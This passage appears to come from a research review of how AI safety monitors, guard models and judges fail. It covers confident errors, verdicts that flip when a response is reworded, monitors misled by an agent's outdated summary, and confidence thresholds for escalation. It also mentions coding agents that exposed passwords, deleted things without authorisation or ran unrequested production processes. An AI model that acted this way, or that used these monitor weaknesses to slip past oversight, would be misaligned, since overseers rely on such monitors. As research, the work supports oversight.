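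The documents were artificial, a language model wrote the labelled texts, and all three versions share one design, so the exact percentages may not apply to other judges. The underlying problem is more general, because no model can lower its confidence in response to text it never received unless the remaining text looks incomplete. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem here, because the texts in the test sets were all far too short to fill the window. The software flagged every request that lost evidence, but the flag shows only that a text was too long. Two thirds of the flagged requests in this experiment still had their evidence inside the window.

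### When every listed answer is wrong

Another way to remove the basis for a verdict is to leave the document intact and remove the correct answer from the options, as Munot did with three datasets. The task in MetaTool is to identify which software tool a request needs, in HotpotQA which passages support the answer to a question, and in ECtHR which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were violated in a case. The easy lists contained random options from elsewhere in the dataset, while the hard lists contained the example's own wrong options, which are more tempting. Munot used lists both with and without the option "none of the above".

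| Options on the list | Mean confidence without "none of the above" (Jev / d1 / GPT-6 Luna Decisions) | Share choosing "none of the above" when offered (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random tools | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 95% / 98% / 93% |
| HotpotQA, random passages | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.71 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| HotpotQA, the example's own wrong passages | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.65 | 84% / 88% / 79% |
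| ECtHR, the ten articles for a case with no violation | 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 37% / 7% / 17% |

The interface caused most of the errors on the easy lists. When Jev had to choose among random tools, its mean confidence was 0.78. When the list had one extra line, "none of the above", Jev chose it 95% of the time, which eliminated nearly all of the errors. Jev could evidently detect that no tool fitted, but it had no way to report this without that option.

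Separate yes/no questions show the same effect of the list. One HotpotQA question is which of two tennis players is older, and two of the ten passages each give one player's date of birth. Jev gave one of these passages a probability of 0.93 in the list, but when Munot asked about that passage alone, Jev gave only a 0.31 probability that it supports the answer. The low figure is reasonable because one date of birth does not settle which player is older. The 0.93 is a comparison with the other nine passages, eight of which were irrelevant.

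Offering "none of the above" did not solve the problem on the legal lists. Jev chose it for only 37% of the cases and d1 for only 7%, so most of these errors come from the models rather than the interface. They may not be failures to notice missing evidence, because the models had the facts of each case and the right answer followed from the court's finding that none of the ten articles had been violated. Someone must allege a violation before a case reaches the court, so one article will usually look relevant, and rejecting it takes legal judgement. Although there were only 153 such cases, the result is good evidence that models can be confidently wrong when an option looks relevant. For a monitor that checks an agent's actions against a list of rules, the equivalent mistake would be to report a violation where there was none.

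GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to answer, so its mean confidences cover only the lists it answered. It refused 46% of the lists of random options, whether or not they included "none of the above", but only about 4% of most other lists. It seems to detect some lists where no option fits, but it gives no reason when it refuses, and it still answered more than half of the random lists. When Munot sent one refused request again with small changes, the model answered once the list contained either a passage that fitted or "none of the above".

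A model can also concentrate probability on one option when nothing distinguishes it from the others. Munot gave each model five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for the other two models. Those two chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. Every copy was correct, so this preference would not have lowered their accuracy. The low entropy came from the position of the options, as with the label bias described earlier.

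### Removing an answer that the model knows

The legal errors might come from ignorance of the law rather than from poor handling of missing answers. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by first checking whether a model could answer the original question. They then replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions that required clinical judgement. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models and model versions. Two versions of Jev dropped from about 78% to about 66%. On the questions each version had originally answered correctly, it chose "none of the above" only 70% to 71% of the time, and otherwise chose an answer it had previously ranked below the right one.

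This design favours any model that overuses "none of the above", because that was the correct answer to every altered question. This may have helped the two models that improved. One of them, Kev-4B, also abstained on 23.9% of questions in a separate test, far more often than Jev. The other, GLiNER2.5-Decide, was among the least accurate models to begin with.

Demir's legal experiment removed the correct holding from only 31% of items, so a model could not do well by always choosing "none". Both kinds of item are needed to interpret the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before extra training, it chose a holding in only 21.8% of the items without a correct one, compared with 30.1% for Jev, but it also answered "none" on 58.1% of the items that did have a correct holding. After training on correct answers, it chose a holding more often when the correct one was missing (38.1%) and answered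 "none" far less often when it was present (7.2%). Its overall accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.9%.

Demir's pilot is one of the few experiments that recorded a general-purpose language model's confidence under these conditions. GPT-6 Luna's wrong choices had a mean stated confidence of 0.91, and its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two typed decision models on the same items. Its stated confidence was still somewhat useful, since treating every answer below 0.90 as an abstention reduced the wrong choices about as much as letting a typed decision model veto them. Many answers can fall below 0.90 even when the mean is 0.91, but an operator would need labelled examples to find a threshold that works. In the full experiment, which did not ask for confidence, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 67% of the items that had no correct holding, compared with 60% in the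 pilot. Asking for confidence may have made the model slightly more cautious, although the pilot had only about 300 such items.

A judge's probabilities may contain a warning that is missing from its verdict. Perplexity's pplx-decider chose "none" for 43.5% of the items that lacked a correct holding, and for 1.8% of those that had one. An operator could treat an item as having no correct holding whenever the probability of "none" exceeds a set limit, even if another option is more probable. With a limit that raised unnecessary abstentions to 4.2%, the same model would recognise 57.7% of the items without a correct holding.

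### Offers to hand over the question

A judge's probabilities may show uncertainty, but in the experiments so far, judges seldom take an explicit option to abstain when they should. Du and colleagues added an "abstain" option to 2,501 medical questions while leaving the correct answer on the list. Jev chose it on about 4.5% of them. Its accuracy on the rest was 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than its original accuracy on all the questions, but only because the questions it skipped were harder. On the questions it still answered, it was 0.1 to 0.3 points less accurate than it had been without the new option.

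Yang and colleagues made the offer more direct by adding an option to hand the question to a stronger model, with an instruction to use it when unsure. On 738 questions from existing benchmarks, Jev used the option 1.6% of the time and handed over 3 of its 40 errors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was 94.5%, essentially the same as the 94.6% it achieved without the option. Removing the same share of questions, starting with those where Jev's confidence was lowest, would have raised accuracy to 95.5%. Jev's probabilities were therefore a better guide to its errors than its decisions to hand over.

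This is probably because the option to hand over and the answers share the same total probability. A judge that is uncertain between two answers might give them 0.50 and 0.40, which leaves at most 0.10 for handing over. The judge hands over only if it treats "this cannot be determined" as the best answer, which it does not necessarily do when it is uncertain between two others.

Training can improve how models use the option to hand over a question. Yang and colleagues split a training set in half, trained a model on one half, and had it answer the questions in the other. For each question it got wrong, they set handing over as the correct response in the final round of training. Kev-4B then handed over 47% of its errors, up from 23%, and Kev-9B handed over 44%, up from 22%. Accuracy did not change when the models were tested without the option.

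This training hardly helped with errors caused by a false statement in the input. To study these errors, Yang and colleagues wrote logs in which a user repeatedly joins and leaves projects, then added a one-line summary of the user's current projects that omitted the latest change. When the outdated state was among the options, Jev chose it between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the length of the log and the number of changes. Averaged by length, the rate rose from 68% for logs of 1,000 tokens to 93% for logs of 20,000. Overall, Jev's confidence barely predicted these errors. When the log contained two changes, Jev tended to be more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it did not (AUROC 0.26). The trained models still handed over only 3% to 9% of these errors, compared with 30% to 40% of their errors on logs without a summary.

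The difference probably arises because a document stripped of its evidence points to no answer, while an outdated summary points clearly to a wrong one. Entropy can be low when the input clearly indicates an option, even if the input is false. The training examples also consisted of questions that a model found difficult, rather than inputs that contained false statements.

Unlike many meaningless inputs, these logs contained everything needed to find the right answer. Jev could sometimes find the contradiction when Yang and colleagues asked it directly whether the summary was correct. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, it rejected 70% of the outdated summaries, while Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned in writing first, rejected 95%. On the longest logs, Jev rejected almost none of the summaries that left out one of two changes. A monitor that reads an agent's own summary of its work could have the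 same problem and repeat the agent's mistakes about what it had done.

### Adding noise in steps

The experiments so far mostly compare inputs that have the evidence with inputs that lack it. Khomiakov and Frellsen instead weakened the evidence gradually and tested whether the judge's accuracy fell as well. If accuracy stays the same however badly they damage the input, the judge may not be using it. The judge, GPT-5 mini with 20 worked examples in its prompt, had to predict a category or a number from a row of a table, such as the species of an iris from measurements of the flower, or classify the sentiment of a text.

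For tables, the researchers added random noise to the numeric columns. They set its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, in decibels:

noise variance = 10^(−SNR/10) × variance of the column

At 20 decibels, the noise has 1% of the column's own variance, and at 0 decibels it has as much variance as the column. For text, they dropped words, swapped letters, and inserted typing errors, with a probability that increased with the severity. They ran each noise level five times and fitted a straight line to the results:

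Pₖ,ᵣ = β₀ + β₁nₖ + εₖ,ᵣ

Here Pₖ,ᵣ is the accuracy in run r at noise level k, nₖ is the amount of noise, and ε is the random variation between runs. For tasks where the answer is a number, R², a measure of fit, replaces accuracy. The slope β₁ is the change in accuracy per unit of noise. On the iris data it was −0.0092 per decibel, so 20 decibels of extra noise would lower accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

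The slope test asks whether such a fall could easily be chance. The null hypothesis is that accuracy does not fall (β₁ ≥ 0), and the alternative is that it does (β₁ < 0). The test statistic is the estimated slope divided by its standard error:

t = β̂₁ / SE(β̂₁)

The test is one-sided because only a fall is the expected response. With six noise levels and five runs each, for example, t would have to be below −1.70 to be significant at the 5% level. Khomiakov and Frellsen call a task sensitive if it passes this test and insensitive otherwise.

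Accuracy fell significantly on 49 of 138 table classification tasks, and the measure of fit fell significantly on 5 of 21 tasks that asked for a number. All four text datasets also showed a significant fall. The count of 49 is approximate. The researchers tried two types of noise, one that preserved the correlations between columns and one that did not, and counted a task as sensitive if either had a significant effect. If noise had no effect on any of the 138 tasks, two independent tests at the 5% level would still label about 13 of them sensitive. Such false positives cannot explain the whole result, since 32 tasks count as sensitive to both types. A few labels also seem inconsistent with the published p-values. A dataset about rice varieties counts as insensitive despite a p-value of 0.037, and one about cervical cancer risk counts as sensitive to both types despite p-values of 0.053 and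 0.094.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the judge may rely on shortcuts or memorised associations in the insensitive tasks. A simpler explanation is that its accuracy was already too low to fall much further. A judge that always predicts a label shared by 62% of the rows is 62% accurate at every noise level, so the slope is zero. Median accuracy on clean data was lower for insensitive tasks (61.8%) than for sensitive ones (69.1%), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 18.6 points, so there may be no real difference. These medians also mean little without the share of the most common label in each dataset, because 62% is poor if one label covers 62% of the rows but good if there are ten equally common labels. If low accuracy is the main explanation, the protocol identifies bad judges, but an ordinary accuracy test would too.

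A good judge can also produce a flat line. Moderate noise does no harm if the categories are far apart. Some tasks had columns that the noise did not touch, and these could still contain most of the useful information, because a dataset qualified if just over half of its columns were numeric. And some real drops in accuracy may not have reached significance, because there were only five runs per noise level and a straight line fits poorly if accuracy drops only at the highest level.

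Adding a final noise level that removes all useful information from the affected columns could separate some of these explanations. If a judge had never done better than always guessing the most common label, its accuracy would not change. A robust judge's accuracy would fall only near the final level. If accuracy stayed well above that of always guessing the most common label even at the final level, the judge would have to be using something else, such as the untouched columns or an artefact of the dataset.

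The text results are clearer, but their differences also need explaining. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, the slope was −0.21 for IMDB's film reviews and −0.42, the steepest of all, for SST-2's single sentences about films. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that IMDB fell less than Yelp's restaurant and business reviews because IMDB has only two labels, so guessing is right half the time, while Yelp has five. But SST-2 also has two labels. Length is a more plausible explanation, since a full review usually expresses its opinion several times. A monitor that reads long records may therefore tolerate a good deal of damage for legitimate reasons.

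This protocol measures accuracy but not confidence, which is its main limitation for judging monitors. In the version of Laya trained on long documents, accuracy fell much more than confidence when evidence was removed. With the usual 512-token window, its accuracy was 76% when all of the evidence was inside the window, 48% when 40% of it was, and 28% when none was. It would probably pass a slope test on those results, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.87 with the evidence to 0.82 without it. An operator who relies on escalation needs confidence to fall as well, and could test this by fitting the same line to the judge's mean confidence at each noise level.

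## How monitors' confidence behaves on realistic material

A monitor in use mostly reads real requests, replies and agent logs, and its confidence can mislead there too. Guard models make errors with high confidence, and a harmless change of wording can reverse a confident verdict. None of the studies reviewed here compares null-test results with these failures on the same monitors, so they don't show whether a null test predicts them.

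### Confident errors by guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often guard models gave wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The tests covered twelve released guard models and a new one, LLaDA-Guard, on seven sets of prompts and responses.

Most guard models read a text and predict its label. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

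s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If both assumptions explain the text equally well, s is zero and the probability is 0.5. This approach is called generative because the model has to account for the whole text, not just the few words that best separate the two labels.

Qwen3Guard ranked harmful items above harmless ones better than any other model, but it made substantially more confident errors than LLaDA-Guard. The paper shows these error rates only in a plot, but it gives figures for related measures, averaged over the test sets. These include F1, which combines the share of harmful items that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are right.

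| Guard model | F1 | ECE | Log loss | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 0.088 | 0.33 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 0.109 | 0.48 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 0.138 | 0.48 | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 0.095 | 0.47 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 93.2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1 | 0.258 | 0.63 | 27.9% |

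Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard assigned to the correct label, so it is high for confident errors. An error made at 90% confidence scores 2.3, and one made at 99.99% scores 9.2. A guard that returned 0.5 for every text would score 0.69. Llama Guard 4 did much worse than that, although most of its verdicts were right and its ECE was lower than Qwen3Guard's. A minority of errors made with near certainty could explain this. If 15% of a guard's verdicts were wrong at 99.999% confidence, those errors alone would add 1.7 to its average log loss.

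Many of the confident errors were probably false alarms. The last column of the table covers harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both had an ECE of about 0.24 on these prompts, but only 0.02 and 0.03 on one set of responses. Lek and colleagues also counted Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label as unsafe, which can only add to its false alarms. The overall rate of confident errors is therefore a rough guide at best for an operator who worries mainly about false acceptance.

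LLaDA-Guard's generative design may not be the reason it is better calibrated. When the same model predicted the label directly, its average F1 fell by about four points, but the researchers did not report its calibration in that mode. Random characters that fit neither label could still get a lopsided verdict, as with any closed list of labels. The two separate scores might reveal the poor fit, but the study did not test this.

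One of the study's experiments comes close to a null test. Lek and colleagues revealed each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and asked the guards for a new verdict at every step. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's probability rose more gradually. A jump can be correct, since one phrase can be enough to show that a prompt is harmful. But the two guards that jumped were also less well calibrated on complete prompts, which would be expected if reliance on shortcuts caused both problems. Two guards are too few to establish a link, and the paper does not correlate jumps with calibration across all thirteen guards.

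### Rewording a response

Confidence should also stay roughly the same when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, so the word "unsafe" may have been enough to lower the score.

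A larger test on six guard models used a small language model to write responses, rephrase them and discard any version that changed the meaning. Of the responses that a guard gave at most a 0.25 probability of being safe, between 36% and 75% had at least one rephrasing that the guard classified as safe. Of the responses that a guard gave at least a 0.75 probability of being safe, fewer than 1% had a rephrasing that the guard classified as unsafe.

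The first range probably overstates the problem. Several of the rates are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that the guards rated few responses as clearly unsafe. A response also counts as reversed if any one of its rephrasings gets the other label, so the rate rises with the number of rephrasings. If each rephrasing had an independent 10% chance of reversing the verdict, 65% of responses with ten rephrasings would count as reversed. A language model checked whether the rephrasings kept the original meaning, and it may have missed some that softened the response. Still, among confident verdicts, reversals from unsafe to safe, which matter most for monitoring, were more common than the opposite.

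Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every version of a response the same score. Using the average score of all versions as the target made reversals rare but lowered accuracy, because the scores drifted towards "safe". A target that gave less weight to outlying scores reduced reversals and slightly raised accuracy for five of the six models. It also reduced ECE by up to 40%, although the training objective did not include calibration.

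The improvement did not extend to every style of writing. When the researchers rephrased responses in styles missing from the training, such as legal jargon or pirate talk, Llama Guard 3 reversed 37% of its confident "unsafe" verdicts, down from 58% before the training. But it reversed 10.0% of its confident "safe" verdicts, up from 6.5%, and Granite Guardian's reversal rate for confident "safe" verdicts rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

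### Incoherent replies

Small language models sometimes produce replies that make little sense, which gives a monitor nearly meaningless input that nobody constructed. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) used a classifier to judge whether twelve language models had complied with harmful requests. Each model received 400 requests in plain form and the same 400 inside published prompts designed to overcome its safety training. One person re-checked about 80 replies per model.

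Agreement between the classifier and the person was lowest for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. In 31.1% of its replies to the second set of prompts, it was unclear whether the model had refused or complied. The highest kappa was 0.91, for two models with around 1% of such replies. Across all twelve models, the correlation between kappa and the share of incoherent replies is −0.98, calculated from Pal's results.

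That correlation does not prove that incoherence caused the disagreement. The models with the most incoherent replies were also the smallest and complied most often, and Pal found nearly as strong a correlation between kappa and the rate of compliance (−0.96). The samples were also small. If half of the 80 replies had been compliant, a kappa of 0.71 would mean about 12 disagreements and a kappa of 0.91 about 4.

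An operator could not reliably have used the classifier's average confidence to find the models whose replies it judged badly. Its average confidence on each model's replies had a correlation of only 0.31 with kappa, which is not significant with twelve models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Among any one model's replies, the classifier may still have been less confident about the ones it got wrong, but Pal does not report whether it was.

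Kappa counts false alarms and false acceptances alike, so it is also unclear which kind of error the classifier made on incoherent replies. At least 1.9% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies counted both as incoherent and as successful attacks. Some of these may have contained harmful fragments, in which case flagging them was correct.

### Reasoning that a monitor may not be able to follow

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and some monitors read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two problems with such text. It may be illegible, meaning a person cannot follow it, or it may have poor coverage, meaning it leaves out reasoning the model needed for its output. Mistaken reasoning is still legible if a person can follow it. Illegible reasoning resembles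 gibberish, while reasoning with poor coverage resembles a document with its evidence removed.

Illegible reasoning does not seem to be common yet. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility but define and measure it differently. It also cites evidence that reasoning may be drifting away from readable language. It proposes that developers regularly publish an average legibility score on a scale from 0 to 4.

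In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well small models can use the reasoning of larger ones. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, gave a small model the first 2%, 4% and so on of each chain, and recorded whether it could reach the correct answer. The average success rate over these lengths measures how useful the reasoning is to a weaker model. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its reasoning was the second least useful.

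Small models then acted as monitors and judged whether a chain of thought was correct. On mathematics problems, their flags were more often right when the reasoning came from a model with a high usefulness score. For one monitor, the rank correlation was 0.90 when the researchers inserted the errors and 0.87 when the errors were natural. On logic puzzles, more useful reasoning again meant fewer false alarms (0.82), but the monitor did not catch significantly more errors. For a safety monitor, hard-to-follow reasoning would therefore mainly cause unnecessary reviews.

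On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the relationship disappeared or reversed after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that the monitors lacked the knowledge to check the facts, even when the reasoning was clear. All these results are correlations between averages for about a dozen models.

Shorter reasoning need not be a problem if it keeps the important steps. *OwlSight* (2026) presents a monitor that kept most of its performance after redundant reasoning was removed. But the compression was designed to preserve the answers and the main logical links, so the test does not show what happens when those are missing. Readable reasoning can also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, even though the experiment did not encourage the model to hide anything.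 A monitor reading such reasoning would see a clearly written calculation that does not support the answer.

None of these studies reports how confident the monitors were, so they cannot show whether a monitor's confidence falls, as an escalation system would need it to, when the monitor reads reasoning it cannot follow.

### Responses unlike those used to validate the judge

Developers usually validate a safety judge on typical harmful and harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges on responses that four language models gave to 100 harmful requests under five kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

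The study reports the AUROC of the judges' harm scores, which here measures how often a harmful response scores higher than a harmless one. Suppose three harmful responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The harmful response scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful responses flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold for flagging is lowered.

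On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC of between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Its curves mostly stayed close to the diagonal, where a judge flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. Moving the threshold would therefore not have helped. (A high AUROC is no guarantee either, since monitors that rank requests well can still miss many harmful ones at the threshold in use, as Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.)

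These figures cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This selection left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and kept the cases most likely to confuse a judge, so the figures do not show how the judges would perform on everything a monitor would read. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round. The study also cannot estimate how much harmful content all the judges would miss, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

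The results suggest that the judges tend to get the same responses wrong. The researchers collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label, and published them as JudgeStressTest. This selection guarantees low accuracy on the set. To check whether such responses are also hard for a judge that played no part in selecting them, the researchers left out one judge at a time and picked the responses that the other three all got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on these responses, and another's from 59% to 30%. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would not have fallen.

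Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for confidence. The study measures agreement as one minus the entropy of the judges' votes, so it is 1 when all four agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, agreement was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong. An operator who escalated only cases where the judges disagreed would have missed these errors.

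### Severity scores for coding agents

An agent's log is longer than a single response and usually contains a lot of legitimate work. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a test of 16 language models as judges of 2,904 coding sessions. The researchers took real sessions and had a language model insert failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions. Each judge read the whole session and rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10.

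A severity score differs from a confidence score because a judge may be unsure whether a failure is minor or catastrophic and still have to return a single number. But operators use both scores in the same way, sending a session to review when its score is above a threshold. A judge that scores everything too low can therefore let serious failures through, even if it ranks the sessions correctly.

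Gemini 2.5 Flash was biased toward high scores and Claude models toward low ones. In the first example below, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests but also ran a full production process, which made changes that were hard to undo. In the second, an agent saved an access token in a shared file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

| Session | Reference score | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
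|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested production run | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Token that is public by design | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

If scores of 7 and above went to review, GPT-5.5 would send both sessions and the other two models would send neither. Claude models often identified a violation correctly but discounted it because the work seemed local or internal. Gemini 3.5 Flash often rated how well the agent had completed its task instead of looking for violations as instructed.

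Running the same model again barely improved most models' scores. If a judge's error consists of a fixed bias b and random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

b² + σ² / n

With a bias of b = 2 points and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1 point, the root mean square error is 2.24 points for one run and 2.02 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs reduces the noise but not the bias, just as majority voting does not correct a judge's habitual false acceptances. The largest models gained the least from repetition because their scores already varied little between runs.

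Averaging different models worked better, particularly when they came from different companies. Apollo Research calculated each model's errors by comparing its scores with the reference scores. The errors of some Claude models correlated at up to 0.78, and those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 0.76. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If two judges' errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.78, averaging them reduces the spread by only 6%, compared with 29% if the errors are independent. The best single model was off by 0.90 points on average, and the best group of three, with one model from each company, was off by 0.82. The researchers chose the groups using the same data, so the gain may be smaller on new sessions.

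The reference scores are a weak point of the study because language models produced them. The models were told which failure had been inserted, and the researchers agreed with their scores in 99 of 100 sessions checked by hand. Any mistake in a reference score would appear as an error for every judge and make the judges' errors look more alike than they are. Such mistakes cannot explain why the pattern was strong among Claude and GPT models but not among Gemini models. Biases shared by the reference process and some of the judges could explain it, and the study cannot rule them out.

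### What monitors respond to

A monitor can also return a confident verdict for reasons unrelated to its instructions. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits guard models and activation probes that check whether a case breaks a written rule. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of its output. The researchers' own probe subtracts the average activity for texts that break a rule from the average for ten or more compliant texts, then scores each new text by how far its activity points in the direction of the difference.

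The probe separated violations from compliant cases with an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation. The average was 0.955 both when the researchers deleted the rule and when they replaced it with a rule from another area. It fell to 0.563 when they kept the rule and deleted the case. The probe therefore responded to the case and made no measurable use of the rule.

On this benchmark a detector can do well without the rule, because most violations simply sound bad. A probe fitted to the sentiment of film reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on the same cases. Ignoring the rule would therefore cost little here, and a harder test is necessary to show that a detector cannot apply it. Sadhu and colleagues built one with 200 groups of four items, in which two rules and two cases are combined in every possible way. A group might look like this:

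| | Record deleted after 400 days | Record deleted after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Every rule and every case appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label on its own. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52, as expected, since they apply fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule but reached only 0.535. A general-purpose model scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. With reasoning, it got all four items right in 74.4% of the groups, compared with 6.25% by chance. The reasoning test used only about 40 groups and one prompt, so it shows that the task is solvable but gives only a rough idea of how much reasoning helps.

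A monitor that cites the right rule may not have applied it, though an operator reading the citation would think it had. In another test, Latent Policy Guard picked the relevant clause from a list 91% to 95% of the time. When the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

Lek and colleagues found a similar problem in guard models that are meant to judge only the response. They paired the same 250 safe responses first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The share classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It rose by less than one point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. Separating the text to be judged more clearly from its context may therefore prevent this error.

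Deleting the rule from otherwise realistic material creates a null test, because a monitor can't determine whether a case breaks a rule it hasn't been given. Sadhu and colleagues measured how well the detectors ranked cases, but not whether their confidence fell when the rule was missing. An operator can check this by submitting the same logs with and without the policy. If the verdicts and confidence stay the same, the monitor is probably not applying the policy.

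### How to test for a link

The thirteen guard models that Lek and colleagues compared would be a good first sample for testing whether null tests predict confident errors. Researchers could give each guard blanks, random characters and prompts with the decisive part removed, then check whether the guards that are more confident on these inputs also make confident errors more often on real prompts. With thirteen guards, a correlation would have to exceed 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. But the guards come from only seven families, and if each family counts as one data point, the threshold rises to 0.75.

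Retraining could provide stronger evidence because it lets researchers compare a guard with its earlier version. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge almost stopped accepting contentless answers, and Pinneri and Louizos's training improved calibration on ordinary responses. Neither study measured the other's outcome, so it is unknown whether fixing one problem also reduces the other.

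## Thresholds on the judge's own confidence

The most common protection against a judge's errors is to accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and escalate the rest. Brom calls this a gate. It is easy to add, because most judges already return a confidence score, and it can work even if nobody knows why the judge errs. However, it misses confident mistakes, including those about meaningless inputs.

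### Setting the threshold from costs

Let an accepted error cost 1 and a review cost r, so that r = 0.1 means a review costs a tenth as much as an error. If the judge is calibrated, a verdict with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c. Accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − c, and escalating it costs r. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

1 − c > r, which is the same as c < 1 − r

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, r = 2/50 = 0.04, and the gate should escalate every verdict with confidence below 0.96. Brom proves that if the judge is calibrated, no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost.

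The rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong on a fraction e of escalated items, the expected loss from escalating an item is r + e, and the threshold drops to 1 − r − e. With r = 0.04 and e = 0.05, the threshold is 0.91.

A monitor usually needs a different threshold for each verdict. Suppose a wrong "safe" costs $1,000, a wrong "unsafe" costs $20 and a review costs $2. The gate should then accept "safe" at a confidence of 0.998 or above and "unsafe" at 0.90 or above. Few judges are precise enough for the higher threshold. Even at a confidence of 1.00, Jev got 4 of 728 Portuguese answers wrong, so accepting such answers would be worthwhile only if an error cost less than 182 times as much as a review.

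Poor calibration can remove the benefit of a gate altogether. One of Brom's tests on Portuguese requests counted an error as ten reviews, so the threshold was 0.9. Reviewing everything would have taken one review per request. With the gate, errors and reviews together were equivalent to 0.248 reviews per request for Jev, but 0.99 for the multilingual version of Laya, or 0.79 after recalibration. When an error counted as 100 reviews, Laya's total was 3.04 reviews per request, or 1.28 after recalibration, both worse than reviewing everything.

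### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe how a gate performs at a threshold τ. Coverage is the share of items it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong:

coverage(τ) = P(c ≥ τ)

risk(τ) = P(wrong | c ≥ τ)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev made 53 errors, a risk of 5.3% at full coverage. Escalating the least confident tenth removed 32 errors and left 21 among the 900 accepted verdicts, a risk of 2.3%. This took about three reviews for each error avoided. Escalating another tenth took about six, and escalating more than that could avoid almost no further errors.

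The input also limits how low the risk can go. Brom proves that accuracy among accepted items cannot exceed what the best possible judge could achieve with the same information. For documents without evidence, the base rates set that limit, and no threshold can raise it. The operator has to supply the missing evidence or keep those documents out of the accepted group.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

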